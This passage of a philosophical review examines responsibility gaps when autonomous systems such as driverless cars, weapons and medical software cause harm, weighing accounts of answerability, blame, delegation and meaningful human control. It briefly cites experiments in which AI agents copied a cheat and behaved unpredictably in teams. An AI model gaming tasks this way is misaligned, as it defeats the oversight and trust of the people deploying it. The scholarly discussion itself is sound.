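When a lorry steered by software instead of a driver hits a pedestrian, Kiener finds many people in the position of Williams's driver. The software engineers who wrote the code were obliged to build in fail-safes, testers to try the system in unusual conditions, compliance officers to keep the safety standards up to date, and interface designers to make warnings clear. The user had to stay within the limits set for the vehicle and be ready to take over. If they all contributed to the crash, they are all answerable for it, even if none of them was at fault.

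Kiener thinks that when many people contribute to an outcome, each can be responsible for all of it. He adopts the philosopher Michael Zimmerman's view that responsibility is not a pie, with smaller slices when more people share it. In Kiener's example, an engineer named Carol has designed a car to speed up when the road ahead looks clear, but its sensors sometimes mistake a brief gap in fog for a clear road. The owner, Dan, has fitted fuel-saving tyres that grip poorly in the wet. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Both the software and the tyres were necessary for the crash. Kiener holds that Carol and Dan are each answerable for the whole crash, because no separate part of it belongs to either of them.

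The account does rule some people out. Carol would not be answerable if she had only designed a backup system that would have caused the crash if Dan's settings had not caused it first, because her system would have played no part in the crash.

Kiener concludes that an abundance of responsibility creates its own dilemma. So many people are answerable that questioning them all is impractical, but questioning only a few would be arbitrary and unjust. The responsibility people want, which is missing in a gap, therefore exists, but they cannot use it.

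This problem is milder than Matthias's, because asking one engineer to explain what forty people did is much less unjust than jailing that engineer for it. Kiener also allows that people whose share was larger may have a stronger obligation to answer, and that it may be right to approach them first, which would make the choice less arbitrary. But the shares are hard to rank. If causing something means supplying the energy for it, a person whose contribution was enough to cause the crash alone did more than someone whose contribution was not. If it means making a difference, the ranking can reverse, because a contribution that was enough on its own makes no difference when another would have sufficed anyway. Families can usually avoid this problem by asking the company, which can find out who did what.

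### Whether Kiener has closed the gap

Matthias and Sparrow were worried about blame, but Kiener's engineers are blameless. *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* observes that writers on responsibility gaps use "responsibility" to mean different things, and that Sparrow was mainly concerned with who could deserve punishment, while Kiener is concerned with who has to explain and justify what happened. Sparrow could therefore accept Kiener's whole account of the lorry and still say there is a gap.

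The choice of example also makes Kiener's task easier. No careful driver could have avoided the child in Williams's story, so the death is an accident, like the lost wheel. The case is harder when a driverless lorry hits somebody any attentive driver would have avoided. The engineers can truthfully say that they did their best when they built the lorry, but that does not explain why it failed to brake for a person in plain view. The victim's family also wants that explanation, and if the system is opaque, perhaps nobody can give it.

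Kiener expects the complaint about blame. He replies that a gap exists only where responsibility is both needed and absent. A fair and workable way of making everyone involved answer for a harm would show respect for victims, maintain trust and encourage care, and he questions what blame would add. He thinks blame may still be appropriate when an inquiry finds somebody at fault, but he sees no reason to look for it when an inquiry has found no fault.

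This is a fair challenge that pessimists need to answer, but it replaces the question of whether anyone is to blame with the question of whether that matters. Kiener has good grounds for saying that somebody is nearly always answerable. But he has not found anyone to blame for the death, and he replies that nobody needs to be to blame. He has therefore moved from rejecting premise 1 of the argument for a halt to rejecting premise 4, that a responsibility gap is a grave moral defect.

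His account is still useful to people who want to fill gaps. In other work, Kiener argues that suitably placed people can take responsibility for harm by AI simply by declaring that they do, and critics object that nobody can create responsibility from nothing. If those people were answerable all along, they would not be creating it from nothing.

### Responsibility without control

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, a 2025 chapter by Lauwaert and Oimann, makes a bolder claim because it is about who may deserve punishment. Lauwaert and Oimann drop control as a requirement and keep three others: the person must have contributed causally to the harm, been able to weigh things up and decide for herself, and had the relevant knowledge. They think the person most likely to meet all three is the user, meaning the commander who deploys the weapon or the occupant of the self-driving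 car.

The user does not know when or where an accident will happen, but the kinds of accident are limited and familiar. Everybody knows that a car can hit a cyclist, or ought to, because people have a duty to consider what the things they use might do. The user weighs this risk against the benefits, such as being able to work on the way, and goes ahead. Lauwaert and Oimann conclude that she has accepted responsibility for the risk, like the epileptic driver. They add that anyone who disagrees must say what is wrong with holding the epileptic driver responsible or name a relevant difference between the two cases.

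The epileptic driver took a risk that she should not have taken, because she was far more dangerous than other drivers. By contrast, a passenger in a well-tested driverless taxi may expose cyclists to less risk than if she had driven herself. Lauwaert and Oimann say that a responsible person need not be punished. But she has to be a fitting candidate for punishment, and the taxi passenger does not seem to be one.

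Their argument is more convincing for the commander than for the taxi passenger. The commander chooses the weapon, can read the test results and decides where to use it. The passenger has done none of these things, and the company that runs the taxis is more plausibly to blame than she is.

Lauwaert and Oimann also consider a case in which responsibility is reduced but not eliminated. A soldier gives a drone a description of a terror suspect, the drone searches for him, and the soldier approves the attack on the person it finds. Because of a manufacturing defect, the drone has found the wrong person. They expect most people to hold the soldier responsible, but less so than if he had used a pistol, because the information came from the drone. Unless somebody else is responsible for the rest, this partial shortfall is a gap under the mismatch definition.

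Their denial is in any case a limited one, given their concession about consequences that nobody could have foreseen.

### An old dispute in new terms

Oimann's paper with Tollon takes no side on whether gaps exist and tries to explain why the debate has made so little progress. They think its participants are continuing the older dispute between the property view and the practice view, mostly without saying so. They sort seven authors by their wording, placing those who base responsibility on capacities such as control and autonomy on the property side and those who base it on evolving practices on the practice side.

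| View of responsibility | Believes there is a gap | Denies there is a gap |
|---|---|---|
| A property of agents | Sparrow, Heather Roff | Danaher, Steven Kraaijeveld, Himmelreich |
| A practice of holding responsible | Nobody they found | Tigard, Mark Coeckelbergh |

They think the cell is empty because people who see responsibility as adaptable are likely to treat a missing culprit as a practical challenge rather than a fact they must accept. The table also explains why Sparrow and Tigard hardly engage with each other. Sparrow says that nobody has the required control, Tigard says that control does not determine responsibility, and neither has given the other a reason to change his mind.

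The sorting is rough. Danaher counts as a sceptic here because of a 2016 paper, but he has since argued that some gaps are real and even welcome. Someone could also hold the position in the empty cell. Köhler, Roughley and Sauer define a gap in terms of whom it is fitting to hold to account, and a supporter of the practice view could use their definition unchanged. She would only have to find a harm for which people reasonably still want a culprit, although blame fits none of the candidates.

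The diagnosis also explains only part of the disagreement. Sparrow and Himmelreich agree in the older dispute that responsibility requires control, but they disagree about whether an officer who launches an autonomous weapon has enough control. A better theory of resentment would not settle that question. Oimann and Tollon themselves say that progress will require concrete cases, because systems differ in their abilities and settings.

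### Which gaps are left

The sceptics have refuted the most alarming version of the claim, in which a learning machine causes harm and nobody is responsible in any sense. People who build, sell or operate a machine that can injure others have duties to guard against injury. If someone is hurt, these people owe the victim an account of what they did, whether or not they could control the machine at the time. A company that answers a bereaved family by saying that its product acted on its own has not met this duty.

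Sceptics have also shown that lacking control at the moment of harm does not by itself excuse anyone. There is therefore no responsibility gap in the many cases where somebody took an unreasonable risk and knew, or should have known, of the danger.

Three shortfalls remain. One is in answerability for the machine's own choices. Engineers can explain why they built and released a system, but if the system is opaque, they may be unable to explain why it acted as it did. Better tools for explaining software could narrow this gap, so it may not be permanent.

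Another gap is in attributability. *Owning Decisions* is about this gap in cases where people make decisions with AI support. If a bank clerk refuses a loan because the software advised it, her refusal may reflect little about her own values beyond a willingness to follow advice. The applicant can demand an explanation from the bank and get one, but the explanation would not make the refusal reflect what the clerk thinks is fair.

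The last is the accountability gap that Matthias described. It is narrower than he thought, because it arises only when everyone took reasonable care and the machine still did something that a human would have been to blame for. No sceptic who rejects premise 1 has found anyone to blame in such a case. Kiener and, on Danaher's reading, Tigard say instead that nobody should look for someone to blame.

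## The claim that gaps do little harm or some good

Several philosophers reject premise 4, that a responsibility gap is a grave moral defect. They agree with Matthias that sometimes nobody is to blame for a harm, but they think this gap is unimportant because nobody needs to be to blame. Some add that the lack of a culprit can be a good thing.

### Königs on why gaps matter little

In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, Königs (2022) examines the reasons for worrying about gaps one by one. Commentators disagree about whether he accepts that gaps occur, but the paper fairly clearly leaves the question open. He does not "categorically deny" them, but he finds it unclear when they arise, because a careless or malicious person is to blame for what her machine does, however autonomous it is. A gap can therefore open only where everybody took proper care, and he asks those who believe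 in gaps to describe such a case. His position is closer to Champagne's reading than to Da Silva's.

One version of Matthias's cancer program example seems to meet his challenge. In this version, a carefully tested program misreads a slide that any attentive pathologist would have read correctly.

Königs then assumes that gaps do occur, and considers why anyone should mind.

| Worry | Königs's answer |
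|---|---|
| People who escape blame will take less care. | Gaps open only where people did take care. Careless people still deserve blame. |
| Victims will go without compensation. | Careless people still owe damages, and it may be fair to make even blameless people pay for harm they caused. |
| Nobody will be able to punish war crimes. | A reckless or malicious commander still deserves punishment. |
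| Armies will break the rules for fighting justly. | Those rules require armies to spare civilians, avoid disproportionate harm and use the mildest means that will work. An army can keep or break them whether or not anyone is responsible. |
| Killing people when nobody is responsible shows contempt for them. | Armies can show respect in other ways, above all by killing fewer civilians. What counts as contempt is partly a convention, and conventions can change. |
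| People will lose trust in the law. | Courts can still punish carelessness, and the law should not cater to a desire for retribution. |
| Victims will have nobody to blame. | Frustration of this kind does not justify so much alarm, and it is odd to want more guilty people in the world so that others can blame them. |

The last answer is better than it may look. A mother whose child dies in an accident may badly want someone to blame. But if she learns that nobody was careless, she also learns that nobody treated her child's life as unimportant. A death through contempt or neglect would add a wrong to the loss, and she has no reason to wish for that.

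His answer about respect is less convincing. Königs suggests that a government could put up monuments to the people its autonomous weapons kill, or that commanders could occasionally observe a minute's silence. The relatives in Sparrow's argument wanted to know why the man died and who decided to send the weapon, and they would learn neither from a monument. Königs misses this because he defines responsibility as being open to praise or blame, which leaves out the duty to explain.

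He also assumes that a gap involves no responsibility at all, so he says little about partial shortfalls. People who use the mismatch definition will say he has left out the most common kind of gap.

### Whether a harmless gap is a contradiction

Champagne, in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, replies that the idea of a responsibility gap nobody need mind makes no sense. He thinks "responsibility gap" works like "calamity". A hurricane far out at sea that troubles nobody is still a hurricane, but it is not a calamity. Similarly, responsibility is a good thing and a gap is the lack of it, so anyone who admits that there is a responsibility gap has admitted that something is wrong. Champagne adds that if Matthias had called it the "responsibility problem", nobody could have accepted that it exists while denying that it is a problem.

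Königs anticipated this in a note, where he says that if gaps are bad by definition, he will simply deny that responsibility gaps exist. Champagne would count that as progress, but it would change nothing for the patient with the misread slide, because whether it is bad that she has nobody to blame can't depend on the word Matthias chose in 2004.

It also does not follow that the absence of responsibility is bad just because responsibility is good. It is good that courts can convict murderers, but a year without murder convictions is not bad if nobody committed murder.

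Champagne has a more substantial argument about incentives. He thinks gaps arise only with machines that are autonomous in a strict sense, something like free will. The makers' decisions do not cause what such a robot does, so pressing them to be careful cannot make it safer. If it began murdering people, he writes, it would make no difference whether Boston Dynamics, the Taliban or Disney had built it. Königs's claim that careless people remain to blame would then be useless, because their carelessness would not have caused any harm.

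But releasing a robot like that would be reckless, so its makers would be to blame. Champagne wants people either to refrain from releasing such robots or to accept the consequences beforehand. Today's machines are nothing like those robots. In Vaid's experiments, whether agents copied a cheat depended heavily on which company had built the model.

### Tragic choices

John Danaher goes further than Königs and welcomes some gaps. His argument in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* is about choices in which two moral obligations conflict and a person has to sacrifice one. He draws on Bernard Williams and Lisa Tessman to argue that such choices leave a moral loss whatever the person does.

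Williams explained this by comparing beliefs with desires. A man who thinks he got married on a Friday drops that belief when he learns it was a Saturday. If he wants to spend the summer in both Aruba and New York and picks Aruba, he may still wish he had gone to New York. Moral conflicts are like conflicting desires in this respect. A doctor who can save only one of two patients still feels the claim of the patient who died.

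Some philosophers reply that nobody can have a duty to do the impossible, so the doctor never had a duty to save both. Danaher does not try to settle this. He thinks it may be enough that such choices seem tragic to the people who make them, or that those people cannot be sure whether they are. That explains the doctor's distress, but it weakens the claim about moral cost. If her guilt is a mistake, colleagues could also relieve it by convincing her that she did nothing wrong.

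Danaher describes three ways of coping:

- People can deny the conflict by persuading themselves that only one of the claims really counted. This keeps them cheerful and able to act, but they are deceiving themselves, and the deception may not last.
- They can accept that the choice is theirs and bear the guilt. This develops moral character, but they may suffer badly, and others may punish them for a choice that had no right answer.
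- They can delegate the choice. Two farmers who cannot agree on how to divide a field may ask an arbitrator to do it. The farmers are relieved of the decision, but somebody else now has to make it.

Danaher assumes that present machines feel no guilt, so delegating a choice to one avoids moving the burden to another person. This benefit would disappear if people then insisted on tracing the choice back to a human and blaming her for it, so they have to accept a responsibility gap to get it.

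He limits the proposal to tragic choices and reliable systems, and warns that people who delegate too often may get worse at making moral decisions. His example of a burden that falls on too few people is content moderators, who look at disturbing posts so that other users don't have to. A review on the legal website Jotwell suggests extending the argument to drone operators and people who review police body-camera footage.

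These examples fit the argument badly. A moderator who removes a video of child abuse faces no moral conflict; he is harmed by having to watch it. Software could spare him that even if the company remained fully responsible for every decision, so protecting him doesn't require a responsibility gap. Drone operators do face tragic choices, but Sparrow's question about what an army owes the people it kills applies again in their case.

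### The last ventilator

Danaher treats the allocation of ventilators early in the COVID-19 pandemic as a typical tragic choice. Suppose a hospital has one ventilator left and two patients, aged 50 and 80, who will each die without it. A doctor who gives it to the younger patient may feel guilty for years, and the older patient's family may never forgive her, even though she could not have saved both.

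Now suppose that the hospital's managers, after open discussion, adopt a program to allocate ventilators, and it picks the younger patient. The same patient dies, but no doctor had to choose. If the program weighs the patients' claims at least as well as the doctor did, the hospital has spared its staff a burden without treating the older patient any worse.

One objection is that her family still deserves an answer from somebody. The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci argues that people who delegate a choice to a machine are as responsible for it as if they had made it themselves. On this view, the managers are responsible for what the program did because they chose to settle the matter with it.

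Danaher replies that deciding to use the program is different from deciding between the patients. The farmers can be right to go to an arbitrator without being responsible for where he draws the line. Danaher also thinks that when a choice is truly tragic, nobody should be blamed for the outcome, even if a human makes the choice.

Danaher seems right about blame. The managers acted reasonably, and punishing them would be unjust. But the family can still ask why the managers adopted this program and how much weight it gives to age. Kiener's account of answerability explains why the managers owe the family a reply, which they can give without admitting guilt. Delegation then relieves the doctor, and the family still has someone to talk to.

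Danaher defends opacity. Some researchers have pointed out that designers of algorithms have to state how they trade one value against another, which makes the tragedy of a choice more visible. Danaher answers that designers could build a system that hides the trade-off, and that this may be an advantage when the choice is tragic. But if a hospital used such a system to allocate ventilators, nobody could tell a family why their mother did not get one. The hospital would be sparing its staff the burden of the choice by withholding an explanation it owes the family.

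A lottery would also spare the doctor, and the family would know that the choice was random and both patients had an equal chance. Danaher accepts lotteries when the patients' claims are evenly balanced, but prefers a program when the claims are unequal or involve too many factors for a person to weigh. But if the claims are unequal, there are reasons to favour one patient. The hospital should be able to state them, so there is little justification for using a deliberately opaque program.

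The example also has little bearing on the gap that worried Matthias. A doctor who made the same choice in good faith would not be to blame, so handing the choice to a program removes no blame that anyone deserved. Danaher notes that his view may be compatible with Tigard's denial that there is a gap at all. By contrast, a driverless car that hits a pedestrian in plain view faces no dilemma, and a human driver who did the same would be at fault.

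### Sparing people from doing wrong

In *The value of responsibility gaps in algorithmic decision-making*, Munch, Mainz and Bjerring (2023) argue that gaps can have value even where no choice is tragic. In their example, a government can use either officials or an AI system to decide who qualifies for financial aid, and both are equally accurate and make the same kinds of mistake. Either way, some people will wrongly be denied aid. But if officials decide, some of them will also be responsible for wrongdoing, which is bad for those officials.

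Doing wrong is bad for the wrongdoer partly because of what follows, such as sanctions, blame and a guilty conscience. Following the philosopher Victor Tadros, Munch and colleagues think it is also bad in itself. They imagine a parent who hears that her daughter Anna and someone called Dora are in hospital after a fight in which one attacked and the other acted in self-defence. The parent hopes that Anna was not the attacker. She would still hope so if both had died and nobody else would ever find out, which suggests that doing wrong makes a person's life go worse even when it has no further consequences for her.

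Munch and colleagues' argument does not depend on anyone feeling a burden. They describe two racists in a personnel department who reject black applicants, one with pleasure and the other out of habit. Neither feels guilty, so Danaher's argument gives no reason to replace them with software. Munch and colleagues think that replacing them would be better for the racists too. That may be true, but the harm to the applicants is a much better reason to replace them.

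One objection is that if doing wrong makes a life worse, doing right should make it better, and automation takes away both. Munch and colleagues reply partly with a calculation. Let each right decision be worth +10 to the person who makes it and each wrong one −10. If officials are right only four times in ten, the average value to them of a decision is

0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 10 = −2,

which is worse than the zero that results when a machine decides. But with officials who are right 95% of the time, the same sum gives 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 10 = +9. Automation would then cost the officials more than it spared them, unless a wrong decision counted more than 19 times as heavily as a right one. Munch and colleagues do think that wrong decisions can count for more, but they don't claim a figure like that.

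Many errors by officials aren't culpable. An official who rejects an application because of a forged document has made a mistake but may have no reason to feel guilty. The argument therefore applies mainly to officials who are careless or prejudiced, and a government could also train or replace them.

Munch and colleagues claim only that there is one reason in favour of gaps, which other reasons may outweigh. They accept that knowing who was responsible can matter for punishing wrongdoers, preventing further errors, and giving victims redress and an explanation. Sparing an official from doing wrong looks like a small benefit by comparison.

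### Whether blame is worth keeping

*A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI* (Gogoshin, 2024) questions the practice of blame as a whole. Sceptics about moral responsibility, such as Bruce Waller, Derk Pereboom and Gregg Caruso, deny that anybody deserves blame simply for doing wrong. They point out that nobody fully controls what made them who they are. If they are right, victims lose nothing they were entitled to when a machine harms them and nobody is to blame.

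This would defeat premise 4 completely. It would also mean that nobody deserves blame for a crash caused by a drunk driver, so banning driverless cars would not bring deserved blame back. But the same reasoning implies that someone who plans a murder doesn't deserve blame, and most people will find that harder to believe than the claim that responsibility gaps are bad. The case against a halt is stronger if it doesn't depend on this argument.

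Gogoshin does not rely on it either, and puts more weight on the harm blame does. People who fear blame may obey the speed limit to avoid a fine, without coming to care about the pedestrians the limit protects. According to Hanna Pickard, whose work Gogoshin cites, people with addictions change their behaviour more successfully when others hold them responsible without blaming them. Offenders from poor backgrounds often cannot make the amends others expect, and then face more blame for failing to.

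Gogoshin takes two more examples from Waller. Toyota once fired assembly workers for mistakes, so they hid faults, and cars left the factory with several defects. The company then started treating reports of problems as useful and looking for causes in the production process, and it became known for quality. Air traffic control made a similar change, and Waller reports that errors fell dramatically.

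These examples are encouraging, but they come without figures, and Toyota changed several things at once, valuing its workers' ideas as well as no longer punishing their mistakes. Customers also still blamed Toyota for bad cars, so the examples support dropping blame inside an organisation that outsiders continue to hold to account. An AI company might do well to protect engineers who report a flaw, but it doesn't follow that the public should blame the company less.

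Gogoshin wants the people a system affects to approve its use beforehand, knowing what it does and how often it fails, and then to treat its errors as lessons rather than grounds for blame. This would give them control over the risks they face, but it depends on knowing the error rate. Vaid's agents showed how wrong that rate can be when a system is used in a new setting.

Gogoshin also denies that the problem is new, because even when one person seems to be at fault, the causes of her action go back further than anyone can see. Llorca Albareda traces the AI gap to older problems about groups, and Oimann and Tollon think the difficulty comes from how people understand responsibility rather than from technology. If it was already rare for someone to be clearly at fault, it might not matter much if AI makes it slightly rarer.

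Many road crashes are somebody's fault, because a driver was speeding, drunk or looking at a phone. Suppose that 5 in every 100 injury crashes by human drivers leave nobody to blame. On Waymo's figures, driverless cars would have 18 injury crashes over the same distance. If half of those left nobody to blame, the number of crashes without a culprit would rise from 5 to 9, even though the total had fallen by 82%. Pedestrians would still be much better off, because fewer of them would be hurt. But the fact that people already lived with 5 such crashes doesn't show that they would accept 9.

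### Incentives in practice

A genuine responsibility gap would not cause some of the harms on Königs's list. It does not let a guilty person go free, because nobody is guilty, and a machine's autonomy does not excuse careless people. It is an empirical question whether victims feel worse when they have nobody to blame and whether developers take less care.

Königs answers the worry about care by saying what careless people deserve, but how much care people take depends on what they expect to happen to them. Suppose a developer can save £1 million by skipping a safety test, and skipping it adds 10 percentage points to the chance of an accident that does £20 million of damage. Skipping the test adds £2 million in expected damage, so the developer ought to run it. If investigators always detect the carelessness and make the developer pay for the damage, skipping the test costs the developer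 more than it saves. If they detect it only one time in four, skipping costs the developer £500,000 on average, which is less than the £1 million it saves.

The developer in this example is to blame every time, so there is no responsibility gap. But an accident caused by carelessness can look just like one that nobody could have foreseen, and the more often real gaps occur, the easier it is to believe a developer who claims there is one. Königs concedes that it may be especially hard to judge how much care a new and unpredictable technology requires, and that people will sometimes get more or less blame than they deserve. He rightly says that this is a difficulty in finding out who is responsible, not a lack of anyone responsible, but the two can have the same effect on the developer's incentives.

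Fear of blame gives a careful developer no further reason to look for undiscovered dangers once it has taken every precaution that others could reasonably expect. Danaher suggests paying victims of unexpected harm from social insurance funds, without making any individual liable. This would compensate victims, but a developer has even less reason to look for unknown dangers if everyone else pays for the harm.

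## Proposals for filling the gap

Optimists agree with pessimists that a responsibility gap is a grave moral defect, and they want more for victims than payments from an insurance fund. But they reject premise 5, the claim that nothing else can remedy the defect, and most of them would assign responsibility to a person or a company when the culprit is missing. A few writers reject premise 3 instead and would hold the machine itself responsible.

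These proposals supply different kinds of responsibility. The hardest gap to fill is in accountability, where everyone took reasonable care and the machine still did something a human would have been to blame for. A proposal can be well worth adopting because it provides an explanation or a payment, even if it does not narrow this gap.

### Signing in advance

Champagne and Tonkens accept most of Sparrow's argument but think he missed an option. A president or general who wants to use autonomous weapons could write a "blank check", agreeing beforehand to take the blame and punishment for whatever the weapons do. She would have to accept these terms to hold the office, in exchange for its prestige, and she would also get the credit if the weapons behaved well.

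The officer need not have done anything to cause the atrocity apart from signing. Champagne and Tonkens think people can create a connection simply by agreeing on it, as they do when they let the word "chair" stand for chairs. They admit that blaming someone for a crime she did not cause resembles scapegoating, but they think informed consent removes the unfairness. They also point out that armed forces already do something similar. A ship's captain accepts blame for her officers' conduct as part of the job, even if nobody can trace that conduct back to her.

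The scheme would give officers a strong reason to be careful. A general who might go to prison if a weapon massacres prisoners will want to see its test results. If nobody is willing to sign, nobody may deploy the weapon. Champagne and Tonkens, who do not endorse such weapons, suggest asking serving officers whether they would sign, and think the answers might be enough to stop the weapons' development.

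*Can we Bridge AI's responsibility gap at Will?* (Kiener 2022) raises the main objection. Suppose an officer signs and the weapon then bombs surrendering soldiers. If she was at fault, perhaps because she ignored bad test results, she is to blame whether or not she signed. If she was not at fault, her signature cannot make her blameworthy, because to blame someone is to judge that she did wrong without justification or excuse. Nobody becomes worthy of hatred by declaring that she is, and Kiener thinks blame works the same way. Criminal punishment has the same problem because it condemns the offender as well as making her suffer.

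This seems decisive about blame, and the ship's captain is not a counterexample. Captains have a duty to train and supervise their officers, so when the officers misbehave, the captain has often failed in that duty. If she did everything right and the navy dismisses her anyway, her dismissal is a burden that comes with the post, and nobody has reason to think worse of her.

Champagne and Tonkens could fall back on strict criminal liability, which allows a court to convict without proof of fault. Kiener replies that the law mostly reserves it for minor offences that carry little stigma, whereas killing prisoners is a war crime. Strict liability also normally places the burden of a dangerous activity on those who gain most from it, and an officer is not the main beneficiary of a war. Her consent might weaken these objections if she had a real choice. But if she has to sign once, when she takes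 up her post, she cannot know what she is accepting liability for. If she may refuse later, there may be nobody to hold liable.

Champagne and Tonkens have a good answer to the last point. If the army needs a new signature for each deployment, an officer who refuses does not leave a gap, because the weapon is not deployed. This gives her a real choice, but the proposal would still jail somebody who did nothing wrong. A court would not jail an innocent man because he had agreed to serve his brother's sentence, and it is hard to see why the officer should be treated differently.

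The scheme also depends on an army's willingness to punish its own officers. In August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The Pentagon decided not to punish anyone, even though people, rather than an autonomous system, had chosen the target.

Existing law offers another way to hold commanders responsible. IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* notes that courts have long dealt with people who direct others to do wrong, and it recommends the legal scholar Neha Jain's survey of the doctrines that could apply to autonomous weapons. These doctrines should help against a commander who uses a machine to commit a crime. But such a commander is already morally to blame, so the only gap in her case is legal.

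### Taking responsibility afterwards

Kiener thinks people can volunteer to be answerable, although they cannot volunteer for blame. By declaring that she takes responsibility, a person acquires a duty to explain what happened. She may also have to apologise, ask how the victim is doing and take precautions against a repeat. She can take responsibility after the harm, whereas a blank check works only in advance.

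The obvious comparison is with promising, since a man who promises to help a friend move house creates a duty by saying so. Kiener borrows an explanation of this power from the philosopher David Owens, who thinks it exists because people benefit from having authority over what others owe them. The friend can insist on the help or release the man from his promise. Kiener argues that victims have a similar interest. A patient paralysed by a surgical robot wants an explanation, but she also wants somebody to owe her one, so that she can demand it or decline to hear it. That gives her an active part in what follows and gives the people involved a way to do something for her.

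A stranger could not help her in this way, and she might reasonably feel insulted if somebody with no connection to the operation claimed responsibility for it. Kiener therefore restricts the power to people who helped develop or use the system, and thinks it is most valuable when the volunteer was close to the harm or contributed a lot to it. He builds on an idea from the philosopher David Enoch, who held that people can take responsibility for things at the edge of their agency, such as their child's bad behaviour, but not for the motion of the planets.

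Kiener thinks volunteering to take responsibility can also be a duty, if the harm is severe and nobody else could take responsibility in a meaningful way, because walking away would humiliate the victim. Goetze, in *Mind the Gap*, a paper with the same title as the Human Rights Watch report, argues that computing professionals must take responsibility for their systems even when they are not to blame. The philosophers Niël Conradie and Saskia Nagel base their case for taking responsibility on relationships and trust. Their argument suits medicine better than traffic, because a surgeon who refused to speak to the paralysed patient would betray an existing relationship, whereas an engineer has never met the pedestrian her software failed to detect.

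One objection is that the declaration is redundant. If the patient badly needs an explanation and the surgeon can easily give one, he ought to give it whether or not he has declared anything. Kiener replies that needing something is different from being owed it. A neighbour may badly want Kiener to be obliged to paint their house, but wanting this does not create the obligation. A person in need may have a general claim on other people's kindness, but this does not mean she is owed something that she can demand or waive. Kiener adds that only a responsible person can properly apologise, and that anyone else can only express regret.

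Kiener's later account of answerability is a bigger problem for the proposal than this objection. On that account, anyone who contributed to a harm and had an obligation to guard against it is already answerable, so the surgeon would be answerable without volunteering. The two papers are consistent, because Kiener assumed a gap in the earlier one for the sake of argument. But someone who accepts the later account has little need for a power to create answerability.

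The power could still have another use, which Kiener mentions at the end of the earlier paper. When many people each have an unclear share of responsibility, one of them could take over the others' shares. This would help with the problem he later raised about driverless lorries, where questioning everyone is impractical and questioning only a few is unfair. If one engineer came forward, the family would not have to choose whom to question.

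But perhaps nobody will come forward, especially if the company's lawyers advise against it. Kiener would therefore make answerability a condition of certain posts, as Champagne and Tonkens would do with blame. Kiener's proposal is much easier to defend, because it is fair to require a blameless person to explain themselves to a bereaved family but not to go to prison. He acknowledges that it closes a gap in answerability but not necessarily one in liability to blame or punishment.

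### Meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci would prefer to design systems so that fewer gaps arise in the first place. Their standard of meaningful human control comes from a 2018 paper by Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, and it has two conditions:

- **Tracking.** The system responds to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, and to the relevant facts around it. "System" here means the machine together with its users and the organisations behind it.
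- **Tracing.** For each relevant action of the system, at least one person involved in its design, development or use knows enough about what it can and cannot do. The same person also understands that others may hold her responsible for it, and is able to live up to that role.

Engineers usually say that someone controls a machine if her actions reliably cause its behavior. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci ask instead whether the machine's behavior fits people's reasons and abilities. By this standard, someone who is nowhere near the machine can control it, and having her hands on the wheel doesn't guarantee that a person is in control.

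Suppose a test car drives itself while a paid operator sits in the driver's seat, ready to take over. Pedestrians and the regulator want it to stop for anyone in the road, including people who cross in the wrong place. If the company has adjusted the software to brake less often because passengers dislike sudden stops, tracking fails, since the car follows the company's reasons at the expense of more important ones.

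Tracing may fail as well. The operator knows that she is supposed to step in, but after several uneventful hours she is unlikely to react within a second. The engineers know that the sensors are unreliable at night, but they assume that the operator will make up for it. Even before the car has hit anyone, nobody has both the knowledge and the ability to act on it. The company could shorten the operator's shifts, keep the car off the road at night, or have an informed manager decide where it may drive. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think that getting this right avoids two unjust outcomes after a crash, making the operator a scapegoat and letting everyone off.

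They do not think self-explaining software would be enough, because investigators might reconstruct a program's reasoning months after a crash that nobody could have predicted. Such software is not always necessary, either. If a manager knows that nobody can predict or explain how a car behaves and puts it on public roads anyway, she can be to blame for that decision. They find it more controversial to say the same of developers, who have less power over such decisions.

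People increasingly cannot keep up with the machines they supervise. The standard of meaningful human control can still be met, because the person that tracing requires may be a designer or a manager instead of someone watching a screen. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci allow in a note that a car could meet this standard without supervision if it drove in its own lane with signs it could read. They doubt that this is possible for machines on present battlefields, or for learning systems that reprogram themselves in ways nobody can show to fit human reasons.

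AI agents are a harder case. A company can limit the damage an agent can do, for instance by giving it access only to copies of files. But tracing also requires somebody to know the agent's limits, and Vaid's experiments showed that a manager who has tested agents only one at a time may not know what a team of them will do. If nobody knows the system's limits, it is not under meaningful human control. Anyone who insists on that standard must then keep the system out of use until somebody does, so the optimists' proposal amounts to a temporary halt for these systems.

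Even when a system meets both conditions, there may be nobody to blame for the harm it causes. Suppose the manager understood the car, accepted her role and allowed it only on roads where it had done well, and it still hit a pedestrian in plain view. Everyone would know to ask her, and she could fully explain her decisions, but she would not deserve blame for them. Meaningful human control cannot rule out such cases, but it should make them rarer by making people more careful and better informed.

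### Companies as responsible agents

Another possibility is that the company is to blame although none of its staff are. Pettit's committee passed a pay cut that each of its members opposed, and he concludes that the group itself made the decision and can be responsible for it. In their 2011 book *Group Agency*, he and Christian List say that a group is fit to be held responsible if it

1. faces a choice that matters morally,
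2. can understand and find out which option is better, and
3. has the control it needs to choose between them.

A car manufacturer with a safety board, a research budget and a procedure for recalling cars could meet all three conditions.

This is a good answer to many partial shortfalls. Suppose a dozen engineers each make a small, forgivable mistake, and together the mistakes kill someone. No engineer deserves much blame, but the company may deserve a lot if it had no procedure for catching such combinations. If its procedures were as good as anyone could reasonably ask for, however, the company is as blameless as the commander, even if it counts as an agent.

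Punishing a company is also awkward. Champagne and Tonkens argue that a fine works only because it hurts people connected with the company, such as those who lose money. In *When to Fill Responsibility Gaps* (2024), Da Silva adds that somebody has to speak for the company when it apologises. A new chief executive may not know why her predecessor released a product, and no executive can give the reasons behind an opaque program's output. There may also be no company to punish. Da Silva imagines a medical program whose parts come from various people working in a garage who are too loosely connected to count as a group agent.

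The philosophers Johannes Himmelreich and Holly Lawford-Smith are unusually permissive about who within a group may bear its punishment. In one of their cases, which Da Silva discusses, a large corporation has contaminated a water supply. It asks a night cleaner who had nothing to do with the contamination to resign and make a large charitable donation on its behalf. Himmelreich and Lawford-Smith accept this if the cleaner freely agrees in return for a generous payment. Da Silva disagrees, and notes that the cleaner could hardly give a meaningful apology. The case also suggests that consent is not enough to make someone a suitable substitute.

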